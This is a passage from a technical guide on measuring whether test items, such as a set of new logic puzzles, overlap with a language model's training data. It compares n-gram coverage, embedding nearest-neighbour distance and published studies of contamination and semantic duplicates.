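Backing off means starting from the longest possible context and shortening it until it appears in the corpus. This method uses both the length of the match and its frequency, but it gives a probability of zero to any word that never follows the matched context. In the fox sentence, "sleeps" never follows "the red fox", so its probability is zero and the perplexity of the whole sentence is infinite. Liu and colleagues therefore mix these probabilities with those of a neural model before computing perplexity.

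*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) scores n-gram novelty with a perplexity based on these probabilities. The paper compares the scores with 8,618 judgements that professional writers made about expressions from human and machine-written fiction. Expressions with higher scores were more likely to be judged creative, but about 91% of those in the top quarter were not, including a whisper "that embarrassed the chairs". Creativity is not the same as distance from training data, but the result is a useful warning for puzzle writers that strange wording is enough to make an old puzzle novel by these measures.

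### Choosing N

If N is too small, coverage mostly reflects people's use of common phrases. Merrill and colleagues measured this on Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was collected, so the Pile couldn't contain copies of them. Only 5% of the token 2-grams in these texts were missing from the Pile, compared with 98% of the 10-grams.

A rough calculation shows why this change occurs. If each token carries *h* bits of surprise, given the tokens before it, a particular run of *n* tokens has a probability of about 2^(−*hn*). A corpus of *T* tokens should then contain about *T* × 2^(−*hn*) chance copies of the run, a number that falls below one when *n* exceeds log₂(*T*)/*h*. Merrill and colleagues assume that 90% of tokens carry at least 1.8 bits, which they concede may be a strong assumption, and conclude that almost all runs of 23 or more tokens in independent text should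 be absent from the Pile. The formula gives a similar limit of about 24 tokens for a corpus of 334 billion tokens at an average of 1.62 bits. Under the same assumption, increasing the corpus to 6 trillion tokens raises the limit by only two or three tokens.

Real text often breaks the assumption of independence, because people quote, copy and reuse boilerplate. Merrill and colleagues took 1,000-token samples from documents in the Pile's held-out validation set and found that 25% of the samples shared a run of 50 tokens with the training set, and 2.4% occurred there in full. The longest match ending at each token averaged 29.9 tokens, compared with 4.7 for the fresh posts and papers. Copies like these would inflate the ordinary level of coverage, so the group should check its 999 calibration puzzles for them.

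Long runs have the opposite weakness, since one changed word breaks them. Suppose someone copies an 80-token puzzle and replaces every eighth token, perhaps the names and house colours. The longest matching runs are then seven tokens long, so coverage is 0.875 at N = 7 and 0 at N = 8, although seven-eighths of the text is unchanged. A single change near the middle would leave coverage high at N = 8 or 13 but reduce it to zero at N = 50.

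Coverage of song lyrics ranges between these extremes. Jha and colleagues searched Olmo 3's midtraining mix for "Never Gonna Give You Up" and found coverage of 94.2% at N = 5 and 56.4% at N = 25, with matches in at least 147 documents. Some of the shorter matches are probably ordinary English, but chance can't plausibly explain 25-word matches that cover more than half the song. A match can also come from a different work. A song by The Weeknd, released after the corpus was complete, has about 20% coverage at N = 7 because it quotes a poem from 1910.

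Researchers often choose N by judgement. Wuhrmann and colleagues used windows of six tokens, which they considered short enough to capture meaningful phrases and long enough to avoid random matches. They looked up windows in which a model had given each token a probability of at least 0.9, and found only 41% of them in its training data. The share was 67% for text about drugs and 25% for nuclear physics. The mismatch between tokenizers may have lowered these figures, but they still suggest that coverage at a fixed N can vary by subject, and that a model can give high probability to a phrase that does not appear word for word in its training data.

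Logic puzzles need care because their clues share much of their phrasing. If the corpus contains the ferret version of the parrot clue, the clue has a coverage of 0.9 even at N = 9. A larger N would exclude this match, but it would also miss a puzzle that was copied with its names changed. It seems best for the group to compute coverage at several lengths, such as 5, 8, 13 and 20 tokens, name one as the main measure before looking at the results, and report the longest match beside it. The group can then use the calibration puzzles to see how much of the overlap is ordinary for the genre.

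### Which measure tracks the scores

Singh and colleagues tried to determine by experiment which measure and which N to use. They compared four measures: the share of matching n-grams, coverage, a form of coverage that can allow a few mismatched tokens, and the longest match. They tested these on 13 benchmarks and seven models whose training data they could search (four sizes of Llama 1 and three of Pythia).

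No agreed list of contaminated items exists, so they judged each measure by how its flags related to the models' scores. They calculated the estimated performance gain, which is a model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the items the measure did not flag. In an invented example, a model that scores 70% on the whole benchmark and 62% on the unflagged items has a gain of 8 points. For each model and benchmark, they chose the cut-off that made the gain largest relative to its standard error.

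The longest match did best, with a statistically significant gain in 54 of the 91 pairs, compared with 33 to 37 for the other three measures. It was also the only measure with any significant gains on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH and the programming benchmark MBPP. Word problems often contain harmless fragments such as "a mosaic with chips of", which cause the measures that add fragments together to flag many items. The longest match did worse on HellaSwag at most cut-offs. HellaSwag is evaluated by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, so even scattered fragments of the right answer might raise its probability.

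Of the four run lengths tested (8, 10, 13 and 20 tokens), 8 gave the best results almost everywhere. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, 67.9% of items had some match at 8 tokens but only 33.8% did at 10, and the largest Llama model appeared to benefit on the items that dropped out. Requiring a phrase to occur several times in the corpus also excluded items that seemed to matter. Allowing up to five mismatched tokens changed almost nothing, because the items stayed in nearly the same order. Only substitutions counted as mismatches, so an inserted or missing word still ended the match.

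These results are good evidence for including short runs, but they don't show that 8 is the best length, since nobody tested 5 or 6. The estimated gains are large (18 points on the programming benchmark HumanEval and 25 on BIG-Bench Hard for the largest Llama model), but some of that may not come from contamination, because questions in common wording may be easier. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their method can favour measures that flag easy items. Choosing the most favourable cut-off for each pair also tends to exaggerate the gain. The models date from 2023, so the best settings for newer ones could differ.

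The choice of measure also depends on the aim. Using the longest match to find copies avoids many false alarms. A group that wants to show its puzzles are new should also report ordinary coverage, which is harder to keep low because it counts every matching fragment.

### The rules developers have used

Developers' own checks have mostly been simpler. According to Singh and colleagues, for GPT-3 in 2020 OpenAI lowercased the text, removed punctuation and treated an item as contaminated if it shared even one n-gram with the training data. The n-gram length ranged from 8 to 13, depending on the benchmark. For GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI instead searched the training data for three random 50-character strings from each item.

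Sampling three 50-character strings from a test item takes little compute, but it can miss a partial copy. Suppose an item has 400 characters and the training data contains only the first half. A string can start in 351 places, and 151 of them put it wholly inside the copied half. If the strings are sampled independently and one match is enough to flag the item, the probability that all three miss is (200/351)³, or nearly one in five.

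Other developers chose different rules in the same period. Google's PaLM team counted an item as contaminated if more than 70% of its 8-grams occurred in the training data. Meta's Llama 2 team looked for matching runs of at least 10 tokens and allowed up to four mismatches. Contamination rates from these teams are therefore not comparable, even for the same benchmark.

Researchers have used similar methods for more recent open models. Xu and colleagues list Llama 3 and OLMo 2 among the models for which researchers measured overlap in n-grams or tokens. The n-gram lengths in the 2026 review by Spiesberger and colleagues range from 10 to 20 units, all longer than the 8 tokens that worked best for Singh and colleagues. Rules that use these lengths therefore probably miss some lightly edited copies as well as most fully reworded ones.

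## Measuring nearest-neighbour embedding distance

Nearest-neighbour distance can reveal reworded copies that an n-gram search misses. If φ(*x*) is the embedding of item *x* and *C* is the set of passages in the reference corpus, the distance is

*d*₁(*x*) = min over *c* in *C* of [1 − cos(φ(*x*), φ(*c*))].

Measuring embedding distance takes a fraction of a second for two short texts but thousands of hours of computation for a full pretraining corpus. The result for a corpus depends on how researchers split it and which embedding model they use.

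### From corpus to distance

Researchers first split the corpus into chunks, because an embedding model can process only a limited length of text. Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024), in *LMD3*, note that most earlier work instead cut texts off at about 512 tokens and so ignored everything after that point. *LMD3* estimates how densely a model's training data surrounds each test question, using chunks of 50 words that overlap by 10 words.

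One embedding model then turns every chunk and every test item into a vector. It has to treat both the same way, because if the items have a prompt template that the chunks lack, even an exact copy will not be at distance 0.

The next step is to scale every vector to length 1. The squared straight-line distance between two such vectors *u* and *v* is

‖*u* − *v*‖² = 2(1 − *u*·*v*),

which is twice their cosine distance, so both distances put the chunks in the same order. Without scaling, straight-line distance also depends on the lengths of the vectors. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, found that this matters a great deal for images. Familiar images tended to have longer vectors, which could put them far apart even when they were alike.

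A search program then finds the chunks closest to each item, perhaps 100 of them. A second model, the reranker, which is too slow to run on the whole corpus, compares the item with these candidates in more detail and reorders them. Finally, the researchers record the distance and keep the matching text so that someone can read it.

The reranker's first choice may not be the chunk with the smallest cosine distance, *d*₁, so the distance recorded for that choice may be larger than *d*₁ but never smaller. Researchers can instead record *d*₁ and use the reranker to decide which matches people read first.

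### One neighbour, several neighbours or a density

The closest chunk is not the only possible summary. If *d*₁ ≤ *d*₂ ≤ *d*₃ and so on are the distances from an item to the chunks in order, researchers can also use the distance to the *k*-th neighbour, *d*ₖ, or the mean of the first *k*. A kernel density estimate uses all *n* chunks and gives near ones more weight:

density(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ *K*(*x*, *c*ᵢ).

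The kernel *K* falls as the distance grows. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which for vectors of length 1 equals exp(−*d*/*h*²) up to a constant factor. The bandwidth *h* sets how quickly the weight falls.

Suppose a corpus contains only three chunks. Their cosine similarities with item A are 0.62, 0.58 and 0.41, so their distances from it are 0.38, 0.42 and 0.59. Item B has its own three-chunk corpus, which contains an exact copy of B but nothing else like it.

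| Measure | Item A | Item B | Which looks more familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosines | 0.62, 0.58, 0.41 | 1.00, 0.30, 0.28 | |
| Nearest distance | 0.38 | 0 | B |
| Second-neighbour distance | 0.42 | 0.70 | A |
| Mean of three distances | 0.46 | 0.47 | A, barely |
| Density, *h* = 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.37 | B |
| Density, *h* = 0.1 | about 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.33 | B |

The distance to the nearest neighbour is the right choice for finding copies, but it describes the surrounding region less reliably because a single odd match can determine it.

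The distance to the *k*-th neighbour is better for judging whether an item belongs to a kind of text that the corpus covers well. It detects copies poorly, because with *k* = 10 it would ignore the nine nearest items even if they were all copies. Sun and colleagues used it to tell whether images came from the same source as a classifier's training images. The best *k* was 1,000 when they searched all of ImageNet and 10 when they searched a random 1% of it, with almost the same error rate. The mean of the first *k* distances did about as well as the *k*-th. The best *k* for text could be quite different, because they used photographs and took the vectors from classifiers.

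The number changes from 1,000 to 10 because the nearest chunk in a 1% sample is on average the 100th nearest in the full corpus, and the tenth nearest is on average the 1,000th. A sample can therefore give a good estimate of how well the corpus covers a region, even though it usually misses a single copy of a test item.

A density estimate is most useful when the number of similar texts matters. Nine reworded copies of a puzzle raise the density more than one copy does, but they may hardly change the distance to the nearest one. The drawback is that researchers have to choose the bandwidth by trial. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used 0.1 to detect copies they had planted and 0.5 to capture a wider range of similarities in pretraining data.

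Density also becomes hard to interpret in a very large corpus. For about 3.5 billion chunks of the Pile, Kirchenbauer and colleagues combined each item's 1,000 nearest chunks with 10,000 random ones:

density ≈ (*k*/*n*) × (density among the *k* nearest) + ((*n* − *k*)/*n*) × (density among the random chunks).

With these numbers *k*/*n* is about 0.0000003, so the random chunks determine almost the whole result. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore examined the two parts separately, and suggest that a text close on average to random texts is not close to any particular text. For the 200 puzzles, the group could use the nearest distance as the main measure and report the tenth-neighbour distance beside it. If it also wants a density, the part from the nearest chunks is the one to use.

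### A pipeline for a whole pretraining corpus

In *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues applied these steps to the complete SmolLM corpora. They measured the novelty of text the models generated, but the steps would also work for test items.

Each of their 512-token chunks shared 50 tokens with the next. They embedded the chunks with GIST, an open model they chose for its balance of speed and quality. They then used FAISS, a vector search library, to find the 100 closest chunks to each text, and reranked those chunks with ColBERTv2, which keeps a vector for every token instead of one for the whole text. ColBERTv2 matches each token of one text with the most similar token of the other and adds up the similarities, so it can capture details that a single vector obscures.

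Before reranking, Davydov and colleagues also cut both the text and its candidates into pieces of 50 to 500 tokens. This helps with short test items. For example, comparing an 80-token puzzle with 80-token pieces of each candidate would show a copied puzzle more clearly than comparing it with the whole chunk.

Building the index took about 8,000 hours on H100 GPUs and 800 hours on ordinary processors, besides the 20 terabytes of storage. One source, the filtered web text of DCLM, accounted for about 4,600 of the GPU hours. Once the index was built, producing all the results for TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, took only about 1.5 GPU hours and 30 processor hours. Most of the computation is therefore done once for each corpus and embedding model, and other researchers can reuse the index if its developers publish it.

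Davydov and colleagues checked whether 100 candidates were enough by counting how often ColBERTv2 moved a chunk from each position in the FAISS list to the top. Most of the chunks that ended up first came from the first 20 positions, and very few came from positions 90 to 100. Reranking still changed the results, moving the second chunk to first place in more than 700 cases. The check can't detect a good match that FAISS placed below 100th, because ColBERTv2 reranked only the first 100. But the steep fall within those 100 suggests that such matches are uncommon, at least for the chunks of about 500 tokens used in the check. The group would need to repeat the check for short puzzles.

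They also tested whether the position of the chunk borders affects the search. They took a sentence of 50 to 150 tokens from near the middle of each of 9,518 web documents. They then split each document into non-overlapping chunks, moved the borders in steps of 50 tokens, and ranked the chunks by their similarity to the sentence. The chunk that contained the sentence had a median rank of 1 wherever the borders fell. Its average rank worsened as the sentence moved towards the end of the chunk, by about one place at most.

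This is reassuring, but each chunk was ranked against only a few others from the same document. In a corpus of billions of chunks, the same drop in similarity could move the right chunk down far more than one place. The sentence was also an exact copy, so the test doesn't show how well the search finds a paraphrase near a chunk border.

The overlap between chunks matters for short items. With 512-token chunks that overlap by 50, a new chunk starts every 462 tokens. For 29 of the 462 possible starting positions, or about 6%, no chunk contains the whole of an 80-token puzzle, though one chunk still contains at least 65 of its tokens. With no overlap, about 15% of such puzzles would be split between chunks, some of them in half. An overlap of 79 tokens would keep every 80-token puzzle whole in at least one chunk.

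### How length and position distort distances

A chunk of training text can contain an entire puzzle and still be far from it in embedding distance. This is because embedding models combine the vectors of all the tokens in a text into one by averaging or a similar operation, known as pooling, so the chunk's vector also reflects the text around the puzzle.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, work out how large this effect is if a chunk's vector is simply the average of the vectors of its *k* sentences. Let *D* be the mean cosine distance between pairs of sentences. When the sentences point in different directions, their vectors partly cancel, and the squared length of the average is 1 − ((*k* − 1)/*k*)*D*. The mean cosine between the sentences and their average equals the length of the average, so the mean distance from the chunk to its own sentences is

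1 − √(1 − ((*k* − 1)/*k*)*D*).

The same formula applies to passages. Suppose a chunk contains a copied puzzle and five unrelated passages of about the same length, with *D* = 0.6. The mean distance is 1 − √0.5, or 0.29, so the copied puzzle probably lies about that far from the chunk, even though the chunk contains all of it. An ordinary held-out puzzle in the running example lies 0.20 from its nearest neighbour, so the copied puzzle could look more novel. If the other five passages are similar puzzles, with *D* = 0.2, the mean distance is only 0.09. All these numbers are invented.

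Real embedding models process the whole chunk together, so the formula is only an approximation. Gao and colleagues tested it by joining ten sentences from scientific papers into one text and embedding the result. They used consecutive, nearby, and random sentences, with 200 trials of each. The more varied the sentences were, the farther they lay from the joined text, with a rank correlation of 0.88. This supports the direction of the effect, but a rank correlation can't confirm the exact distances.

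Pooling can also make two long texts seem close although they share little, because averaging draws their vectors towards a common centre. Some researchers attribute this to length itself, because of how a model's attention mechanism handles long inputs. Gao and colleagues argue that length matters mainly because longer texts tend to cover more topics. Under either explanation, the best chunks are about as long as the test items and cover one topic each.

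However, short chunks greatly increase the number of vectors to compute and store. Cutting Olmo 3's six trillion pretraining tokens into 512-token chunks with a 50-token overlap gives about 13 billion vectors, while 128-token chunks with a 79-token overlap give about 122 billion. For the 100 billion midtraining tokens, the shorter chunks give only about 2 billion vectors. The group could therefore use short chunks for the midtraining data, embed each post-training entry separately, and use long chunks for the rest. It could then cut the retrieved long chunks into smaller pieces. It would have to treat the calibration puzzles the same way.

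Position within a chunk matters because many embedding models give more weight to the beginning of a text. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) compares the embedding of a full text with the embeddings of its parts. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large on one dataset, the cosine similarity to the full text was 0.87 for the beginning, 0.75 for the middle and 0.73 for the end. The beginning of a text may also summarise the rest, which could explain part of the difference.

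A controlled experiment rules out that explanation. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) took 250 questions and moved the sentence containing each answer to different places in the same document. The models they tested consistently gave the document a lower score when the sentence came later. A copied puzzle at the end of a chunk will therefore tend to look farther away than the same puzzle at the start. Larger overlaps between chunks help, because a puzzle that comes late in one chunk may come early in the next.

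### What the embedding model treats as similar

Distances from different embedding models fall in very different parts of the range from 0 to 1. When Gao and colleagues embedded the same sentences with three models, the mean distance between pairs was about 0.2 for e5-large, 0.6 for bge-large and 0.8 for all-mpnet. A nearest-neighbour distance of 0.38 would be well below the mean for all-mpnet but above the mean for e5-large. The three models perform about equally well in practice, so none of these scales is wrong.

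The order of texts by embedding distance may also reflect more than meaning. Fayyaz and colleagues found that the models preferred exact word matches, short documents and documents that repeated the name in the question. For example, one model failed to match "Esteban Gomez" with "Estevao Gomes". When they combined several of these biases, even the best models chose the document with the answer over a misleading one less than 10% of the time.

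Changing the names in the puzzles could therefore increase the distance to a copy even though the logic is the same. The models in the experiment were built to match questions with documents, so others may behave differently. But researchers can't assume that wording has no effect on an embedding just because it is meant to represent meaning.

A general-purpose embedding also may not measure the kind of similarity that matters in training. In *Analyzing Similarity Metrics for Data Selection for Language Model Pretraining*, Sam, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2025) compared embeddings from three ready-made models, BERT, Universal Sentence Encoder and Gecko (a newer model designed for retrieval), with two embeddings from a small language model they trained on the corpus itself, the Pile. One of these two averages the vectors the model assigns to individual tokens, which ignores word order, and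 the other averages the vectors in its final layer.

In one test, Sam and colleagues clustered the texts by embedding and checked whether the texts in each cluster were about equally hard for a larger model to predict. They calculated the variance of the larger model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, across the whole corpus and divided it by the average variance within clusters. Random clusters score 1, and higher scores are better. Both embeddings from the small language model scored much higher than the ready-made ones at every cluster size and stage of training they examined. Gecko generally did no better than the older models.

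In another test, they used each embedding to choose a varied training set of 200 billion tokens, then trained a model on it and averaged its scores on 23 tasks. The final-layer embedding gave the best average, 53.8, followed by Gecko at 53.3, BERT and the token average at 53.1, and Universal Sentence Encoder at 52.9. Randomly chosen texts gave 51.9. The differences between embeddings are small, and each average comes from three training runs.

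The preprint concludes that all the embeddings were useful for choosing training data, but in the abstract of the conference version, Sam and colleagues call the ready-made embeddings "not well-suited" to this task. Both descriptions fit the results, since every embedding improved on random selection but the best one came from a model trained on the same corpus.

Neither test measured how well an embedding finds duplicates. The paper's examples of texts from the same cluster have similar themes but very different content, such as texts about two historical figures from different countries. An embedding that groups texts like this may be good for judging whether a puzzle is a familiar kind of text but poor for deciding whether two puzzles are the same. In small experiments, Kirchenbauer and colleagues also found no significant difference between embeddings from the model under study and those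 from a small retrieval model. A retrieval model therefore seems a reasonable first choice for finding reworded copies, and an embedding from a small model trained on the reference corpus is worth trying for judging whether a puzzle is a familiar kind of text.

### Approximate search and corpus size

An exact search compares the item with every chunk. Most large systems save time with approximate search, which may sort the vectors into groups in advance and look only in the groups nearest to the item. If the true nearest neighbour is in another group, the search returns a chunk that is farther away. This error can only make an item look more novel than it is, provided the program computes the final distances from the original vectors.

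Some indexes also compress the vectors, and a distance computed from compressed vectors can be too large or too small. Sam and colleagues reduced their embeddings to 64 dimensions to make clustering practical, and found that keeping more dimensions gave better clusters for every embedding they tested. It is safer to use compression only to find candidate neighbours, then recompute their distances from the full vectors.

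For a small test set, an exact search may be practical. Kirchenbauer and colleagues searched all 3.5 billion of their chunks exactly, though with a proprietary distributed system. Thirteen billion vectors of 768 numbers, at two bytes each, occupy about 20 terabytes. A machine that reads 2 gigabytes a second could read them all in under three hours, comparing each vector with all 200 new puzzles and 999 calibration puzzles. If that is too slow, the group can run the exact search for a random subset of puzzles and report how often the approximate search found the same nearest neighbour.

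Even with a perfect search, distances depend on the size of the corpus. As the corpus grows, the nearest and *k*-th nearest distances can only shrink or stay the same. But adding unrelated text usually lowers density estimates, because the formula divides by the number of chunks.

The mathematics in Sun and colleagues gives a rough idea of how fast the nearest distance shrinks. In a space of *m* dimensions, they estimate the density around an item from its *k*-th neighbour as

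density ≈ *k* / (*b* × *n* × *r*^(*m*−1)),

where *r* is the straight-line distance to that neighbour and *b* is a constant. The exponent is *m* − 1 because vectors of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere. If the density stays the same while the corpus grows, *r* has to shrink in proportion to *n*^(−1/(*m*−1)). Cosine distance is half the square of *r*, so it shrinks twice as fast on a logarithmic scale.

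Text embeddings have hundreds of dimensions but probably vary mainly in a smaller number of directions, and that number should replace *m* − 1 in the formula. In a hypothetical example, making a corpus 100 times as large with text from the same mixture of sources would reduce a typical nearest distance of 0.38 to 0.24 if that number were 20, but only to 0.35 if it were 100. Text length can also shift the scores. Davydov and colleagues found this even for human text known to be absent from the corpus, so they divide the scores of model-written text by those of comparable human text.

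### Checking the result with a second embedding model

If the 200 puzzles look far from the training data under one embedding model, the reason could be a peculiarity of that model, so the result is worth checking. Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023), in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, compared benchmarks with two pretraining corpora and found that, outside multilingual datasets, different similarity measures often didn't correlate even with each other.

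One way to compare two models is to see whether they find the same neighbours. *Situating Sentence Embedders with Nearest Neighbor Overlap* (2019) recommends this partly because it works on any corpus without human labels. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) defines the overlap for *N* items as

(1/*N*) Σ |*A*ᵢ ∩ *B*ᵢ| / |*A*ᵢ ∪ *B*ᵢ|,

where *A*ᵢ and *B*ᵢ are the sets of *k* nearest texts that the two models find for item *i*. If the models each return ten chunks and agree on four, those ten-chunk lists contain 16 different chunks between them, and the overlap is 4/16, or 0.25.

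Different embedding models often retrieve different nearest neighbours for the same query. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2024) compares the ten closest chunks that various models retrieved and finds little overlap, even between models whose embeddings are similar overall. Overlap was usually highest between models from the same family, so a second model from the same family is a weak check on the first one's results.

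Distances can be reliable even when two embedding models' nearest neighbours overlap little. If a puzzle has no close relative in the corpus, hundreds of chunks may be about equally far from it, and the models can easily return different ones. Both models should find a reworded copy if the corpus contains one. The group should therefore compare the distances as well as the neighbours.

Embedding a full pretraining corpus takes more compute than any other step, and embedding it again with a second model would double that compute. Running the second model only on the candidates that the first one found takes much less compute, but it can't find a copy that the first model missed. A compromise is to run both models on the same smaller corpus, containing all the midtraining and post-training data and a random sample of the pretraining data. The first model's distances to this smaller corpus have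 to be computed separately, since its distances to the full corpus will generally be smaller.

Because the two models use different scales, the group should convert each puzzle's distance into a rank among the 999 calibration puzzles. In an invented example, a new puzzle lies 0.38 from its nearest neighbour under one model and 0.11 under the other, but both distances are larger than those of 970 calibration puzzles. The puzzle is therefore unusually remote under both models. The group can report the rank correlation across all 200 puzzles and the number that are remote under both models.

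The most informative puzzles are those the two models rank very differently. If one model ranks a puzzle 970th and the other ranks it 40th, someone should read the closest match from each. The second model's match may be a copy with different names, which the first model failed to find, or an unrelated puzzle that also describes a street of coloured houses.

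## Testing both measures on known duplicates

N-gram coverage and nearest-neighbour distance sometimes give different results for the same test item. Together, the two results suggest what kind of match the corpus contains.

| | Small embedding distance | Large embedding distance |
|---|---|---|
| **High coverage** | A copy, exact or lightly edited | New content inside shared boilerplate |
| **Low coverage** | A paraphrase or translation | New text, or nonsense |

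The ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data are copies. Their coverage is 1, and their distance is close to 0 as long as the chunk contains little besides the puzzle.

*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang et al., 2023) gives a paraphrase of a GSM8K problem. The original begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day", and the paraphrase begins "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". The rest changes in the same way, so the two versions share no run of more than four words. A training text containing this paraphrase would add nothing to the item's coverage at N = 5 or above, but a good embedding model should place the two versions close together.

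A translation has a small distance only if the embedding model has learned both languages. Yang and colleagues note that most models give different embeddings to the same prompt in two languages. A translated copy can therefore have low coverage and a large distance, as a new item would. A new item can also be mistaken for a copy. In one example from Yang and colleagues, embedding similarity barely distinguished a reworded question about American history from other questions on the subject.

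Boilerplate raises coverage even when no content is copied. Yang and colleagues show two algebra questions from MMLU that each ask whether two statements are true. The statements differ, but the four answer options ("True, True", "False, False" and so on) form an identical run of 12 words, which is enough to trigger any rule that looks for 10 matching words. Both questions are about group theory, so an embedding model might put them fairly close together. It should put a question with the same options but two statements about medieval law much farther from either of them.

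### New text or nonsense

An item with low coverage and a large distance may be new, or it may simply make no sense. Deliberately scrambled text would get the same result.

Saakyan and colleagues compared n-gram novelty with the judgements of 26 writers. An expression counted as creative if a writer judged that it made sense by itself, fitted its context and was original. When the perplexity score rose by one standard deviation, the odds that a writer judged the expression creative roughly doubled. Most of the highest-scoring expressions were still not judged creative, partly because the writers found only about 7% of all expressions in the sample original.

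Familiar wording can also express something new. About a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average perplexity, and 8% were in the lowest quartile. One was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which a writer praised for showing a character's emotional distance. A puzzle could likewise combine stock clues into a deduction nobody has set before.

Saakyan and colleagues found that the writers were less likely to judge that an expression fitted its context when its wording was more novel, but only in the passages written by two OLMo models. They found no such relationship in the passages written by humans. A team that uses a language model to draft test items should therefore be especially careful with the items that score as most novel.

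Logic puzzles are easier to check for sense than fiction. A program can confirm that the clues allow exactly one solution, which rules out nonsense but doesn't show that the puzzle is new. For other kinds of test, someone has to read the items. Saakyan and colleagues asked GPT-5 to find the expressions that didn't fit their context, and it scored 13.5 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, compared with 2.3 for random selection.

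### String matching against embedding matching

In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared string and embedding matching on text that a model had probably memorised. They prompted OLMo 2 13B with little more than the marker that opens a user's turn, so the model wrote its own questions and answers. They then searched the model's 939,000 fine-tuning examples for the closest match to each output.

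Their main string measure was the normalised Levenshtein similarity,

1 − (number of edits) / (length of the longer text),

where the edits are the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions of single characters that turn one text into the other. One output had the same arithmetic question, worked solution and correct answer as a training example, but different wrong options. The string similarity was 0.699, well below the cut-off of 0.9 that Google had used for Gemini 2.5, so the pair didn't count as a match. The embedding similarity was 0.986.

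Barbero and colleagues estimate that string matching undercounts the memorised data by at least a factor of ten. That factor depends on the cut-offs chosen for the two measures. They set the embedding cut-off at 0.95 after reading random samples at different similarity levels. High similarities were common with this embedding model. Even when they prompted the language model with only a generic start-of-text marker, its outputs had an average similarity of 0.857 to their closest training examples.

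The result is also weaker evidence about n-gram coverage than it seems. Levenshtein similarity compares two whole texts, and it gave consistently lower scores to longer outputs, whereas coverage is based on shared runs anywhere in the item. The two arithmetic questions share a run of about 13 words and symbols, so a search at N = 8 would have found the copy that Levenshtein similarity missed.

A newer kind of search lies between exact matching and embeddings. Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026), in *SoftMatcha 2*, describe a program that finds runs similar to a query even if some words differ or if one text has a few extra words. It builds up each possible match one word at a time and drops any beginning that never occurs in the corpus. For a query of *m* words, let *c*ᵢ be the cosine similarity between the vectors of the *i*-th word in the query and in the match. If both have the same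 number of words, their similarity is

1 − log_β(1 + Σ(β^(1 − *c*ᵢ) − 1)),

with β = 10,000. The worst-matching word largely determines the result. For "gold medal" and "bronze medals", the word similarities are 0.63 and 0.85, and the formula gives 0.62. Extra or missing words lower the score, though common ones such as "the" lower it very little.

In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of these soft searches took under 0.28 seconds, using a 21.6-terabyte index. Yoneda and colleagues report that the program found contaminated benchmark items that existing methods had missed. It should work well for finding a puzzle copied with a few substitutions, but it would probably miss a thorough paraphrase because it preserves word order. It would also match the parrot clue with the ferret clue because their words are similar, even though they state different facts.

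### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

These examples show how each measure can fail, but not how often it fails on duplicates that nobody planted. Spiesberger and colleagues investigated this in the training data of Olmo 3. They count a training text as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. A duplicate can therefore be a more general problem, or one with a different story that needs the same algorithm.

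The researchers embedded about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3 Instruct's training text, covering 1% of the pretraining and midtraining data and all the post-training data. This took two days on eight H100 GPUs. The main results are for two sets of programming problems, MBPP and 468 problems from Codeforces. For each problem, they selected the 0.1% of training texts with the highest cosine similarity to it. From these they took either the closest 100 or a random 100 in each of five datasets. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each text was a duplicate of the problem, and Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the pairs that Flash accepted.

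The proportion of pairs that were duplicates rose steeply with cosine similarity. It was under 1% below a similarity of about 0.35 (a distance above 0.65) and climbed fastest between 0.4 and 0.7. Above 0.8 (a distance under 0.2), it was between 60% and 85%, so at least 15% of even these close pairs were not duplicates. These figures apply to one embedding model and two kinds of programming problem, so they may not hold for logic puzzles.

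Most of the duplicates were not simple paraphrases. Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model classify 1,150 confirmed pairs for Codeforces and 1,200 for MBPP.

| Relationship to the test item | Codeforces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Same algorithm, different problem | 63.2% | 42.9% |
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
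| Translation into another human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Other | 1.9% | 12.0% |

Some researchers would call the first group related problems rather than duplicates. That is reasonable if a team claims only that a model had never seen its puzzles, but not if it claims that the model had to work out a new method.

Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs themselves to estimate the judge's error rates. The judge accepted at least 96% of the pairs they considered exact or equivalent. When the training problem included the test problem as a special case or component, the judge missed 30.4% of the Codeforces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates in any category. They conclude that their estimates of how many problems have duplicates are lower bounds.

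This conclusion may be too strong, because false positives accumulate when a judge examines many matches for each problem. If a judge mislabels 1% of non-duplicates as duplicates and its errors are independent, the chance that it mislabels at least one of 100 is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The second judge should lower the error rate, but the published rates seem to describe the first judge alone. The first judge made no errors on 23 unrelated Codeforces pairs, but 23 pairs are too few to rule out an error rate of several per cent.

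### Looking beyond the nearest neighbour

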